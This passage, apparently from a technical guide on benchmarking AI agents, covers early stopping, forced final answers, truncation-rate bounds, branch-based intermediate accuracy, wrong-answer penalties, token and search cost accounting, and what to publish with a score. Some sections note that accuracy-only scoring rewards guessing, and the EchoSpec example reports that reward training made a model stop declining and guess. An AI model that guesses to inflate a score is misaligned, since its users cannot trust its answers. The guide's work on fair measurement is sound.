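To save money, testers can also stop a run before it reaches any limit. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains two statistical models on other agents' past runs on the same benchmark. One estimates how likely the current run is to succeed, and the other how likely it is to fail. If either estimate passes a set threshold, the harness stops the run and records the predicted outcome as the score.

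Shi and colleagues describe a software repair that took 45 steps. The agent fixed the fault at step 23 with its only change to the program's source code. It spent the remaining steps testing, so stopping at step 23 would have given the same score for about half the cost.

They tested the method on 16 agents on SWE-bench Verified, 37 on TerminalBench, which has command-line tasks, and 22 on Toolathlon, a test of tool use. To predict each agent's results, they trained the two models only on runs by other agents. For TerminalBench, they ran one version that excluded training runs with the same language model as the tested agent, and another that excluded runs with the same harness. The table shows results at the thresholds they recommend.

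| Benchmark | Steps saved | Average change in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.0% | 1.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new language model | 25.4% | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new harness | 17.7% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon | 23.0% | 0.9 points |

On SWE-bench Verified, the method stopped about 35% of runs and correctly predicted the results of 95% of them. It therefore recorded the wrong result for about 1.7% of all runs, or roughly nine of the 500 tasks. Only three of the 16 agents changed rank, each by one place. A lower threshold saved 63.4% of steps but changed scores by an average of 4.1 points.

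Predictions of success were much less reliable on TerminalBench. With a new harness, only 69.0% of the runs that the method stopped as successes would have succeeded, while 91.8% of its failure predictions were correct. Shi and colleagues therefore used only the failure predictions to rank agents on TerminalBench and Toolathlon. Every mistake then counts a successful run as a failure and lowers the agent's score. OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6 points on TerminalBench, compared with an average loss of 2.0 in that version of the test.

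The method may put an agent that works in a new way at a particular disadvantage. If older agents nearly always failed after repeating the same action many times, the method may stop a new agent that would have recovered.

Shi and colleagues recommend using the method to compare versions of an agent during development, and using full runs for published scores. A tester who uses it should label these results as predictions and log them separately from both forced answers and runs that reached a limit. A judge can check a forced answer because the agent wrote it, but a predicted result may come from a run in which the agent never produced an answer.

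## How forced final answers change measured accuracy

If the harness demands an answer from every run that reaches its limit, the score combines answers the agent chose to give with answers it had to give. One formula separates the two:

A = V + T × F.

A is the measured accuracy, and V is the share of all runs that end in a correct voluntary answer. T is the truncation rate, and F is the share of forced answers that are correct. A forced reply with no usable answer counts as wrong.

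In the invented pilot of 100 runs, 44 had ended with a correct voluntary answer by turn 25, and 42 were still unfinished. If the harness had prompted for a final answer in those 42 runs and a third of the answers had been right, accuracy would have been 44% + (42% × 1/3) = 58%. A tester who scores unfinished runs as zero would report 44%.

*UOPD* (2026), a study of how to train agents, treats unfinished runs differently in training and testing. It limits its search agent to eight turns. In training, a run that reaches the limit without an answer scores zero. In the final tests, the agent gets one more turn, in which it cannot search and must answer. Its test score could therefore be higher than its training score, even on the same questions and with no further learning.

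### Filling in the missing numbers

When a paper gives A and T but not V or F, a reader can still work out limits for them. Only a share 1 − T of the runs finished voluntarily, so V cannot be higher than that. Forced answers can add at most T to the score, so V cannot be lower than A − T. The score with unfinished runs counted as zero therefore lies in this range:

max(0, A − T) ≤ V ≤ min(A, 1 − T).

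If A is greater than 1 − T, some forced answers must have been right, and

F ≥ (A + T − 1) / T.

A model's F changes with the limit. A strict limit stops runs on easy questions as well as hard ones, when the agent has little evidence, while a generous limit stops mostly runs on hard questions, when the agent has plenty. Two agents with the same limit also reach it on different questions, so the one with the higher F is not necessarily better at answering when forced.

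A fair comparison of two ways of getting the final answer uses the same unfinished runs for both. The voluntary answers are then identical, so the overall scores differ only by T times the difference in F. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) shows this with models that reason without tools. It cut off their reasoning at 1,500 tokens and compared several ways of getting an answer from what they had written. The best method, Jev, beat forcing the model to answer by 4.1 percentage points over all questions, but by 8.6 points on the questions where the model was cut off before it had finished. Anyone testing a new final prompt should therefore look at the unfinished runs separately.

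### A factory agent with ten tool calls

*Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (Dragic, Rio and Ifrah, 2026) tested an agent on questions about a fictional bicycle factory, such as how many orders were late for each type of customer. The agent must find the answers in 64 data tables and a knowledge graph, a network of linked concepts, rules and tables. Its seven tools include ones for listing an item's connections, searching descriptions and querying the tables. A program marks the answers, with no language model as judge.

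The agent, based on DeepSeek V4-Flash, received its limit at the start and a warning after using about 80% of its calls. With a limit of ten calls, it reached the limit without answering voluntarily on 118 of 258 questions. Its accuracy across all 258 was 63.6%, or about 164 correct answers.

Only 140 of the 258 runs finished voluntarily, so even if all 140 were right, at least 24 of the 164 correct answers came from runs that had reached the limit. This agrees with the paper's description, in which an agent that has used up its calls "must answer before completing its search". If Dragic and colleagues had scored the runs that reached the limit as zero, accuracy could not have exceeded 140/258, or 54.3%, so forcing final answers added at least 9.3 points.

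The real gain was probably larger, because some voluntary answers must have been wrong. In the paper's main tests, which allowed 45 turns, the same model got 87.6% of these questions right. The table shows what different levels of accuracy among the 140 voluntary answers would imply.

| Voluntary answers correct | Forced answers correct | Accuracy with unfinished runs scored as zero |
|---|---|---|
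| 100% | 24 of 118 (20%) | 54.3% |
| 95% | 31 of 118 (26%) | 51.6% |
| 87.6% | 41 of 118 (35%) | 47.5% |

Some of the forced answers may have been correct by chance. Of the 258 questions, 48 have a yes-or-no answer. If these questions were equally common among the unfinished runs, about 22 of those runs had one, and tossing a coin would have got about 11 right.

Accuracy rose sharply as the call limit rose from 10 to 30, with no measurable gain from there up to 50. At a limit of 30, only 11 of the 258 runs reached the limit without answering voluntarily, so forced answers could account for at most 4.3 points of the score. On a smaller version of the test with 148 questions, the number of such runs fell from 62 to 3 as the limit rose. The average number of turns also levelled off, at about 13 on the larger set and 11 on the smaller one.

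Forcing final answers therefore makes a curve like this look flatter, because it raises accuracy most at the lowest limits. If accuracy at 30 calls was about 87.6%, it was 24 points higher than at ten calls. The difference would have been at least 29 points if unfinished runs had been scored as zero. A tester who uses such a curve to choose a limit should plot V as well as A.

The warning also makes the distinction between voluntary and forced answers less clear. It came after eight of the agent's ten calls and signalled that the run had to finish soon, so some of the 140 voluntary answers may have been hurried. Without the warning, more runs would probably have reached the limit.

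### GPT-5 at six turn limits

*W&D*, from Salesforce AI Research, gives forced-answer scores for a wide range of limits. It tested GPT-5 with medium reasoning on the first 100 BrowseComp questions, forced the model to answer when it reached the limit, and varied how many tool calls the model had to make in each turn. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of turns in brackets.

| Turn limit | 1 call per turn | 2 calls per turn | 3 calls per turn | 5 calls per turn | 8 calls per turn |
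|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% (9.7) | 45% (9.6) | 48% (9.2) | 53% (9.1) | 56% (10.0) |
| 25 | 55% (20.3) | 62% (17.4) | 68% (16.0) | 65% (15.6) | 67% (13.4) |
| 50 | 60% (31.9) | 63% (26.5) | 66% (21.0) | 64% (18.4) | 65% (15.7) |
| 100 | 66% (45.7) | 68% (27.1) | 68% (23.8) | 60% (19.9) | 63% (15.2) |
| 150 | 70% (49.8) | 66% (26.2) | 73% (21.0) | not tested | not tested |
| 300 | 67% (54.7) | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

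Without any tools, GPT-5 got 8% right.

The paper does not give truncation rates, but the average number of turns gives a minimum for how many runs reached the limit. With one call per turn and a limit of ten, the 100 runs took about 970 turns out of a possible 1,000. Each run that stopped early used at least one turn fewer than the limit, so at most about 30 runs stopped early and at least about 70 reached the tenth turn. Of the 44 correct answers, at least about 14 therefore came on the tenth turn.

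This is well above what guessing from memory would achieve. At the no-tools rate of 8%, 70 runs would produce about six correct answers, and probably fewer, because the unfinished questions were harder than average. Many of the agents forced to stop must have found something useful.

The result is more extreme with eight calls per turn. The average number of turns rounds to 10.0, so at most five runs stopped early and at least 51 of the 56 correct answers came at the limit. If the harness had scored every run that reached the limit as zero, accuracy would have been at most 5%. Some of these agents might have chosen to answer on their tenth turn anyway, but the harness gave them no other option. They also saw a countdown and may have planned to search until the end.

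For the other set-ups, the average doesn't give the truncation rate. With five calls per turn, the runs saved about 90 turns in total, which could mean that 90 runs stopped one turn early or that ten stopped nine turns early.

The table also shows that the accuracy of a forced answer depends on what the agent could collect first. An agent that answers on its tenth turn has made nine calls if it makes one per turn, and at least 72 if it makes eight. With a limit of ten turns, the agent scored 12 points higher at eight calls per turn than at one. With a limit of 100 turns, the extra calls brought no clear benefit.

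With only 100 questions, many of these differences could be chance. The standard error of a score p from n questions is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

which is about 4.7 points for a score of 67%. The scores of 66%, 70% and 67% at the three highest limits are therefore indistinguishable, and the apparent dip at 300 turns means nothing. The rise from 44% to 66% is much too large to be chance. With five and eight calls per turn, accuracy seems to fall as the limit rises from 25 to 100, but by only five and four points.

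The first 100 questions may also be easier than the rest. On all of BrowseComp, GPT-5 with parallel calls scored 62.2%.

### What unfinished runs had already found

A forced answer is unlikely to be right if the agent has not found the evidence, so a tester can estimate the effect of forcing answers by checking what the unfinished runs had retrieved. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested six agents and scored unfinished runs as wrong, but also recorded whether each agent had retrieved at least one document sufficient to work out the answer.

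Based on the reported percentages, Tongyi DeepResearch had retrieved such a document in about 120 of its 315 unanswered runs, and Kimi K2.6 in about 43 of its 137. On the 366 questions where some agents had retrieved one and others had not, the agents without one were right 2.2% of the time.

Tongyi scored 52.2%, with 38.0% of its runs unanswered. Forcing final answers could have raised the score to at most 90.2%, if every forced answer were correct. If only the unanswered runs with sufficient evidence could be answered correctly, the maximum falls to about 67%. The real result would be lower, because an agent can have a document without understanding it.

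Even a small gain from forced answers could have changed the ranking. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B ranked one place above Tongyi, with a score of 55.2%. It left 1.3% of its runs unanswered, so forcing answers could have raised its score to 56.5% at most. Tongyi would have overtaken it if about 12% of Tongyi's forced answers had been right.

In *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model supply missing answers after its runs ended. They replayed each unfinished conversation and started the model's reply with the tag that opens an answer, so the model could only complete the answer. This produced an answer in about 93% of cases, though that figure doesn't measure how many were right. They added these answers before comparing systems because doing so can change the ranking.

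On two sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, however, Wang and colleagues added answers for the conventional search agents but not for Sieve, the new system they were testing. Any correct answers they added would therefore help only Sieve's competitors. Partway through the project, they also introduced a rule to request an answer when the context window is 90% full, so some later tests used it and earlier ones did not. Readers can check each run's settings file to see whether the rule was on.

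### Asking for an answer at every turn

An agent can have the evidence and still not have the answer. Soudani and colleagues tested for this directly by asking the agent for an answer at every turn. They asked in a copy of the conversation (a branch), so the original run continued undisturbed.

In the notation of the search loop, where hₜ is the history at step t, the harness draws twice from the same model:

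(τ′ₜ, rₜ) ~ π(· | hₜ) and (τₜ, aₜ) ~ π(· | hₜ).

The first draw produces reasoning and an answer rₜ, which the harness grades and then discards. The second produces the agent's normal next action. Intermediate accuracy at step t is the share of questions for which rₜ is correct. Because the agent may reply "no candidate" instead of guessing, this accuracy can be lower than it would be if the agent had to give an answer.

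Branches separate two abilities that a final score mixes together, which are finding the answer and stopping in time.

| Answers in the branches | How the run ended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from some turn on | Correct voluntary answer | The agent finished, perhaps later than necessary |
| Correct from some turn on | Limit reached | The agent had the answer but did not stop, so forcing would help |
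| Correct, then wrong | Wrong voluntary answer | The agent found the answer and abandoned it |
| Never correct | Limit reached | Forcing would mostly produce a guess |

Soudani and colleagues applied the method to seven agents on BrowseComp-Plus, with up to 100 turns per run. Four of them (WebWeaver, a ReAct agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-oss-20b and AgentCPM-Report) came close to their final accuracy after several turns and gained little from later turns. AgentCPM-Explore also approached its final accuracy quickly, but it tended to stop once it had the right answer. Only GLM-4.7 and Tongyi improved gradually throughout their runs. In one example, an agent could have answered correctly at turn 8 but did not do so until turn 23.

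This is partly because, as a run went on, searches returned fewer new documents and more that the agent had already seen. After several turns, they stopped returning new relevant documents. In one of Tongyi's runs, on a question about a football match, the agent had already found the right answer but kept repeating the same search about video reviews.

When Soudani and colleagues added their controller, which can redirect or stop a search, average accuracy across the seven agents rose by about three points and searches fell by an average of 14 per question. Tongyi changed most, with accuracy rising from 37.9% to 47.9% and searches per question falling from 77.8 to 33.6. These results don't isolate the effect of stopping, because the controller also suggested new searches. The controller can also stop a search too early, as it did in the run where Tongyi had found the film *Lipstick* but had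 not yet named it.

With branches, a tester can use a single set of long runs to plot forced-answer accuracy at every limit. For a limit of L research turns plus one answer turn, the score is the share of all runs that either gave a correct voluntary answer by turn L or were still unfinished and had a correct answer in the next branch. As with an ordinary pilot, this works only if the agent doesn't know its limit. The branches should use the same final instruction as the main test, including the same rule about "I don't know".

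One correct branch may be luck, since a model can name the right candidate at turn 8 and a different one at turn 9. It is safer to count an agent as having the answer only if it was right in two or three branches in a row. Branching at every turn roughly doubles the number of model calls, while branching every five turns gives nearly the same curve with far fewer calls.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues made a similar estimate without branches. They counted a correct run as still correct under a lower limit if the agent had retrieved a sufficient document before reaching that limit. They estimated that each agent would keep 86–92% of its accuracy with a limit of 20 searches, and at least 97% with a limit of 40. They warn that this assumes the agent would give the same answer if it had to stop early, which is what branches test.

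### Forced answers as guesses

Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, tested forced answers in a system where one role searches and another writes the answer from the documents. They trained the answering role to reply "unknown" when the documents are insufficient, then made it answer the questions that had received that reply.

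| Model | Correct when it chose to answer | Correct when forced after declining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | 12.9% |

These are averages over seven sets of questions. For Qwen3-8B, forced answers ranged from 4.5% correct on the hardest set to 20.7% on another.

Being forced did not cause the whole difference, because the questions the model declined were harder or had worse evidence. The result shows that the model tended to decline questions it was likely to get wrong. The result is also a poor estimate of F in a test with a limit, because Park and colleagues forced answers from a model that had rated its evidence insufficient, while a limit also stops agents that would have found the answer with one more search. The 20% or more in the factory test fits this, though the agents and questions were very different.

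An ordinary accuracy score rewards such guesses, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". *EchoSpec* (2026) shows that training on this kind of score can make a model decline to answer less often. It trained Qwen2.5-7B with Search-R1, a common method for search agents that rewards only correct answers, and tested the model on questions for which the search collection no longer contained the evidence. The model declined to answer 47% of these questions before training, but only 3–14% within 100 training steps.

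### When wrong answers cost points

In many uses, a wrong answer is worse than none. A tester can reflect this by subtracting a penalty λ for each wrong answer:

score = share correct − λ × share wrong.

Forcing an answer that has a probability p of being right changes the expected score for that run by p − λ(1 − p). This is positive only if

λ < p / (1 − p).

Qwen3-8B's forced answers are correct 10.9% of the time, so forcing lowers the score once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.12 points. For the factory agent, the break-even penalty is about 0.26 points at its minimum of 24 correct answers out of 118.

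Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It answers voluntarily in 60, getting 48 right and 12 wrong, and reaches the limit in the other 40. If the harness forces an answer in all 40, the agent gets 10 right. If the harness also allows "I don't know", the agent answers only the 12 of those 40 questions it is fairly sure about and gets 8 right. The last column subtracts half a point for each wrong answer.

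| Policy at the limit | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy | Points with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as zero | 48 | 12 | 40 | 48% | 42 |
| Force an answer | 58 | 42 | 0 | 58% | 37 |
| Force a reply but allow "I don't know" | 56 | 16 | 28 | 56% | 48 |

Forcing every answer gives the highest accuracy but the lowest score with the penalty, because it adds ten right answers and 30 wrong ones. Allowing "I don't know" loses two right answers but avoids 26 wrong ones. This helps only if the agent can judge how likely it is to be right, as Park and colleagues' model could after training. An agent that declines at random would lose right and wrong answers in equal proportion.

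The tester has to choose the penalty before the test and state it in the prompt. With a half-point penalty, an agent should answer only if it is more than one-third likely to be right, and it can't follow that rule unless it knows the penalty.

### Whether forced answers should count

The main argument for counting forced answers is that it gives an agent credit for what it found. If they aren't counted, an agent that has identified the right person and is checking one last date scores zero, the same as an agent with no candidate. Many products also limit searches and give the user an answer when the limit is reached, so a test that scores those runs as zero would underestimate those products.

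Scoring unfinished runs as zero also discourages checking. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent that uses extra turns to verify its answer risks reaching the step limit and getting no credit, whether or not its caution was justified. An agent that submits its first plausible answer avoids this risk. Forcing a final answer removes most of the disadvantage for agents that verify.

A score that includes forced answers does not show how often an agent fails to finish. Suppose two agents both score 60% on 100 questions. One gives 58 correct voluntary answers and two correct forced ones, and the other gives 30 of each. A company whose own program does not force answers would get far worse results from the second agent. Forcing also rewards guessing, especially on questions with few possible answers.

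The objection about hidden failures is serious only if the tester publishes a single score. If the harness labels forced answers, the tester can calculate accuracy with and without them from the same runs, because the agent behaves the same way up to the limit. The exception is an agent that knows it will get a last chance to answer. It may keep searching until the limit, as GPT-5 seems to have done with eight calls per turn, which would make its score without forced answers misleadingly low.

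Accuracy with forced answers makes sense as the main score when the agent's real users would also get an answer at the limit, and voluntary accuracy when they would not. Either way, the tester should also publish the other score and the truncation rate. If the two scores rank the agents differently, neither ranking alone is enough to show which agent is better.

The results should also separate wrong answers from missing ones. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) does this with fixed rules. A reply counts as a failure if the model did not complete it, it reached the token limit without an answer line, or the program could not read the judge's verdict. It counts as an abstention if the answer line says the model cannot answer. A third group contains replies that give several answers or one too hedged for the judge to credit. All three groups stay in the total when the paper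 calculates shares of all responses, so an agent cannot improve its score by failing to reply to the hardest questions.

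## Calculating and recording what a run cost

Twenty searches can cost a tester a few cents or several dollars. It depends on how much text the agent carries from turn to turn, which model reads it and what the search service charges. Liu and colleagues combine these in one formula for the cost of answering a question:

cost = token cost + Σᵢ (cᵢ × Pᵢ).

Here cᵢ is the number of calls the agent made to tool i, and Pᵢ is the price of one call. The token cost covers new input, cached input (text reused cheaply from an earlier request) and output, each at its own price. Some providers add a fourth token price for storing text in the cache.

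The price per call can change the calculated cost a lot. Liu and colleagues charged a flat $0.001 for every search and page visit, an average from their own experiments. At that rate, the 101 calls their BATS system made per question cost 10 cents, out of a total of about $1.10. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a fee of $10 per 1,000 searches, ten times as much. Charging that fee for the 87 searches among those calls would raise the total to about $1.90.

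### What testers often leave out

A harness may use other models besides the one being tested, and may pay for things other than tokens and searches:

- **Page summaries.** Some harnesses have a cheaper model condense each page before the agent sees it. Anthropic estimates that a large documentation page has about 25,000 tokens and a research paper about 125,000. The agent's own token count includes only the summary.
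- **Sub-agents.** An agent may start other agents and give each a part of the task. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model can coordinate more than a thousand of them, so the lead agent's tokens may be a tiny part of the bill.
- **Checking.** In BATS, the step that verifies answers produced 12,000 of the 69,000 output tokens per question.
- **Retries and repeated runs.** If a run crashes and the tester starts it again, both attempts cost money, although only one counts towards the score.
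- **Failed tool calls.** Anthropic doesn't charge for failed searches, but other services may. The agent also spends tokens reading the error and deciding what to do about it.
- **Sandbox time.** A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent can run code. Anthropic provides it free with its search tool. Otherwise it charges $0.05 an hour after the first 1,550 hours each month, with a minimum of five minutes per use.

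The cost of grading should be a separate item. It is part of the cost of the test, but a customer who uses the agent never pays it. Including it in the agent's cost would also make the agent look more expensive when the tester switches to a better judge.

### Why long runs are expensive

The harness resends the conversation at every turn, so the model reads the early parts again and again. Suppose the fixed prompt has s tokens and each turn adds d tokens, made up of the model's reply and the tool's result. In turn k the model reads s + (k − 1)d tokens. Over n turns, the total input is

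ns + dn(n − 1)/2.

With s = 2,000 and d = 3,000, ten turns use 155,000 input tokens and a hundred turns use about 15 million, or 97 times as many. For long runs, the second term dominates, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the input.

An agent can reduce this by making several calls in each turn. Suppose 500 of the 3,000 tokens are the reply and 2,500 are the result of one call. In the hundred-turn run, the agent then makes 99 calls before it answers. If it made three calls per turn, with replies of the same length, it would get the same 99 results in 34 turns and use about 4.6 million input tokens.

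The tool descriptions in the fixed prompt also add to a run's cost. Anthropic's browser tools add about 6,600 tokens to each request, or 660,000 over a hundred turns.

### What caching and compaction change

Caching leaves the number of tokens the same but lowers the price of most of them. For most of its models, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and 0.1 times the normal price to read it back. If the cache works at every turn, the harness stores each piece of text once and reads it back in every later turn:

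tokens stored = s + (n − 1)d

tokens read back = (n − 1)s + d(n − 1)(n − 2)/2.

Compaction reduces the number of tokens because the agent continues from a short summary. The next table applies both methods to the hundred-turn run, using the Claude Opus 5 prices that took effect on August 31, 2026, as listed in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026). It includes the cost of writing each summary, assumed to be 5,000 tokens long, but leaves out the agent's other output.

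| Harness | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 15.1 million | $75.25 | $9.24 |
| Compaction at 200,000 tokens | 8.7 million | $43.57 | $6.22 |
| Compaction at 50,000 tokens | 3.0 million | $15.62 | $4.13 |

Caching alone saves 88%, but the cost still grows with the square of the number of turns, because the total amount of text read back does too. With regular compaction, the cost grows only in proportion to the number of turns. The table assumes that the agent needs a hundred turns with or without compaction, but an agent that loses a useful detail in a summary may have to search for it again and so need more turns.

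A harness can also delete old tool results. When Liu and colleagues did this in BATS, cached input fell from 918,000 to 393,000 tokens per question, and accuracy hardly changed (from 24.3% to 24.6%). The cost fell only from about $1.20 to $1.10, because cached input was already cheap.

The cache can expire during a run. If a search or a queue delays the next request by more than five minutes, the harness has to store the whole conversation again. For a conversation of 150,000 tokens with Claude Opus 5, that costs 94 cents, compared with 7.5 cents to read it from the cache. A slow search service can therefore raise the token bill even if the agent does the same work.

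### One bill, line by line

In this invented run, Claude Opus 5 takes 40 turns to answer a question, with the same s and d as before. It makes 30 searches, two of which fail, and visits nine long pages. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, summarises the pages. The token prices are those of August 31, 2026, and the search service charges one cent per successful search, as Anthropic's does.

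| Item | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, input stored in the cache | 119,000 tokens | $6.25 per million | $0.74 |
| Opus 5, input read from the cache | 2,301,000 tokens | $0.50 per million | $1.15 |
| Opus 5, output | 20,000 tokens | $25 per million | $0.50 |
| Haiku 4.5, input | 225,000 tokens | $1 per million | $0.23 |
| Haiku 4.5, output | 22,500 tokens | $5 per million | $0.11 |
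| Successful searches | 28 | $0.01 each | $0.28 |
| Failed searches | 2 | Free | $0.00 |
| **Total** | | | **$3.01** |

Grading adds about one cent, which the tester lists separately. A tester who counted only the main model's tokens would report $2.39, about a fifth too little. Without caching, the run would cost $13.22.

The usage counter in Li's harness would omit another part of the bill, because it counts new input tokens, output tokens and tokens read from the cache, but not tokens written to the cache. Here that would leave out 74 cents. Anthropic tells customers to calculate their total input by adding new input tokens, tokens written to the cache and tokens read from it.

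### Why dollar figures go out of date

Prices differ between versions of the same product line. The next table applies three sets of prices to the main model's tokens from the bill above. Anthropic gives no price for storing text with Fable 5.2, so the table uses an assumed price of 1.25 times the input price, the usual ratio.

| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cache reads, per million | Cost of the same tokens |
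|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $4.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 | $3.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 | $2.45 |

The three models would use different numbers of tokens in practice, but the table uses the same counts for each to isolate the effect of price. Only the price of cache reads changed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and the cost fell by 36%. A reader can make this calculation only if the tester has published the count for each type of token, not just a total of 2.42 million input tokens.

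Pricing rules change too. In October 2025, Anthropic billed an entire request at a higher rate if its input exceeded 200,000 tokens. In the hundred-turn example, the last 33 requests would have exceeded that threshold. Anthropic has since dropped the surcharge for Claude 4.6 and later models.

The same tokens can have several prices on the same day. Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait (batch processing), 10% more for processing only in the United States, and double for faster output from Claude Opus 5. Large customers may negotiate discounts. A tester should therefore calculate the published cost from standard list prices, give the date of those prices, and mention any discount separately.

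New models also make old results look expensive. Suppose the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, or about 3.6-fold in six months. A score that cost $3.01 per question in spring would then cost about 84 cents by autumn. Much of that saving would come from switching to a newer model, so the cost of running the original agent would fall by less.

Raw counts of tokens and calls do not go out of date when prices change, because anyone can multiply them by current prices or by the prices of a different search service.

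### Why averages mislead

The cost of a run grows faster than its length, so a few long runs can account for much of the bill. In a hypothetical test of 200 questions, the total cost is $260.30, an average of $1.30 per question. The median is $0.85, and one run in ten costs more than $3.10. The 127 runs that end in a correct answer cost $0.90 on average, while the 73 failed runs cost $2.00 on average and account for 56% of the total.

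A company can use the average cost per question to estimate the total for a thousand questions. The median is the cost of a typical question, and the 90th percentile helps in setting a spending limit for a single run. Separating the cost of solved runs from that of failed runs shows how much the company could save by recognising hopeless runs earlier.

The average is also the figure that depends most on the turn limit. Suppose that 30 of the 200 runs reach a limit of 40 turns and cost about $3 each. If the tester raised the limit to 80 and those 30 runs used all 80 turns, they would cost more than $8 each. The average for the test would rise from $1.30 to about $2.10, while the median would stay at $0.85.

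The average number of tool calls can also mislead, because it doesn't show how many runs reached the limit. In the BrowseComp tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 22.8 searches with a limit of 30, but 43% of its runs used all 30.

The same applies to time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 compares a single agent with a team of five on BrowseComp. The team took only 20% of the single agent's time on average, but the slowest questions dominated that average. The team was typically about three times as fast on questions that earlier Claude models had got wrong more than half the time, and no faster on those they had always answered correctly.

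Costs differ even more between tests. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes HAL, a leaderboard whose 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks cost $40,000. The average was $1.84 per run, but the cost of running one agent through a whole benchmark varied by a factor of about 10,000.

### What to publish with a score

A score is much easier to interpret if the tester publishes a short record with it. The table shows an example for the invented test of 200 questions.

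| What to record | Invented test |
|---|---|
| Questions | 200, one run each, on November 3, 2026 |
| Model | Claude Opus 5, high reasoning effort |
| Harness | Version 2.3, public code, no compaction |
| Search engine | ExampleSearch, ten results per query |
| Limits | 40 research turns plus one answer turn; 60 minutes of clock time |
| What the agent knew | Neither limit |
| Policy at the limit | Tools disabled and one request for a final answer, with "I don't know" allowed |
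| Truncation rate | 30 of 200 runs (15%): 28 reached the turn limit and 2 the time limit |
| Share of answers forced | 27 of 197 (13.7%); the other three truncated runs ended in "I don't know" |
| Accuracy with forced answers | 127 of 200 (63.5%, standard error 3.4 points) |
| Accuracy without them | 118 of 200 (59.0%, standard error 3.5 points) |
| Calls by tool | 3,100 successful searches, 60 failed searches, 900 page visits |
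| Tokens, Opus 5 | 12.6 million stored in the cache, 150.6 million read from it, 2.2 million output |
| Tokens, Haiku 4.5 (page summaries) | 13.5 million input, 1.35 million output |
| Total cost | $260.30, at list prices of August 31, 2026, and one cent per successful search |
| Cost per question | Average $1.30, median $0.85, 90th percentile $3.10 |
| Average cost by result | $0.90 if correct, $2.00 if not |
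| Costs outside the total | $2.00 for grading; $4.10 for three runs repeated after an outage |
| Time per question | Median 6 minutes, 90th percentile 19 minutes |

Readers can use the record to estimate performance and cost for their own systems, which they couldn't do from the score alone. A company whose product stops at the limit without an answer should expect 59.0% rather than 63.5%. If its search service charges a tenth of a cent per search, the search fees fall from $31 to $3.10, for a total of $232.40.

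Along with the time a run took, the tester should record which company served the model and how many runs were in progress at once, because both can affect how fast the model responds. Anthropic points out that its scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, depend on response speed because each task has a fixed time limit.

The harness should also log which model answered each request. Anthropic automatically passes some questions on biology and cybersecurity from Claude Fable 5.2 to less capable models. When a provider reports such a switch, UK AISI's Inspect software calculates the cost at the prices of the model that answered. If it has no prices for that model, it uses the requested model's prices and gives a warning. Inspect also logs the number of turns, the token limit, what the limit counts and how much of it the run used.

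### A corrected limit

The wording of a limit can change how readers understand a score. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% on BrowseComp as a single agent with a limit of 10 million tokens. Its best score, 88.5%, came from a harness in which an orchestrator copy of the model cannot search but starts sub-agents and waits for their results. Anthropic's system card, published on May 28, 2026, originally said the orchestrator had "a 1M token limit". Anthropic corrected this to "an unlimited token budget" on June 3.

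The original wording could have led readers to conclude that the orchestrator outperformed the single agent with a tenth of the single agent's limit. From the corrected wording, readers can't tell how much of the 4.2-point gain came from the harness and how much from extra tokens. The limit in either version doesn't cap the whole system's total, because each sub-agent also has its own context window of 200,000 tokens. However, Anthropic plots accuracy against the tokens each system used and acknowledges that the multi-agent harnesses used more. Recording actual use protects readers from this kind of error better than stating a limit does.

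The system card also shows why the harness version belongs in the record. Anthropic changed its BrowseComp harness by blocking more websites that might contain the answers and by using the same compaction and reasoning settings for every model. It then retested its older models, and their scores differ from those it had published before. The token budget also varies, from 10 million for Opus 4.8 in May to the 3 million that Li's guide of June 25 gives for the latest published results.

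### Searches that fail silently

Li warns that a search service can reject requests (throttling) without raising an error in the harness. Automatic retries do not help, because they respond only to failed requests, and the request to the model succeeds. Instead, the agent usually repeats the search.

Anthropic does not charge for failed searches, so a throttled test may look cheap and its cost figure can hide the problem. A tester who records successful and failed searches separately will notice that too many failed.

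Li recommends searching the transcript for the messages `rate_limit_error` and `too_many_requests`, and running fewer questions at once if they appear. The transcript printed in Li's guide shows that code returned a result but omits the result, so testers should save the complete responses and search those. If throttling affected many runs, they should repeat the whole test more slowly, because repeating only the questions the agent got wrong would give it a second chance at them.

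### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers some of this record, but most of that guidance is recent and voluntary. The US standards agency NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary practices for testing language models and agents, and says one of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) says that test results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to acknowledge that some users of those results are not technical.

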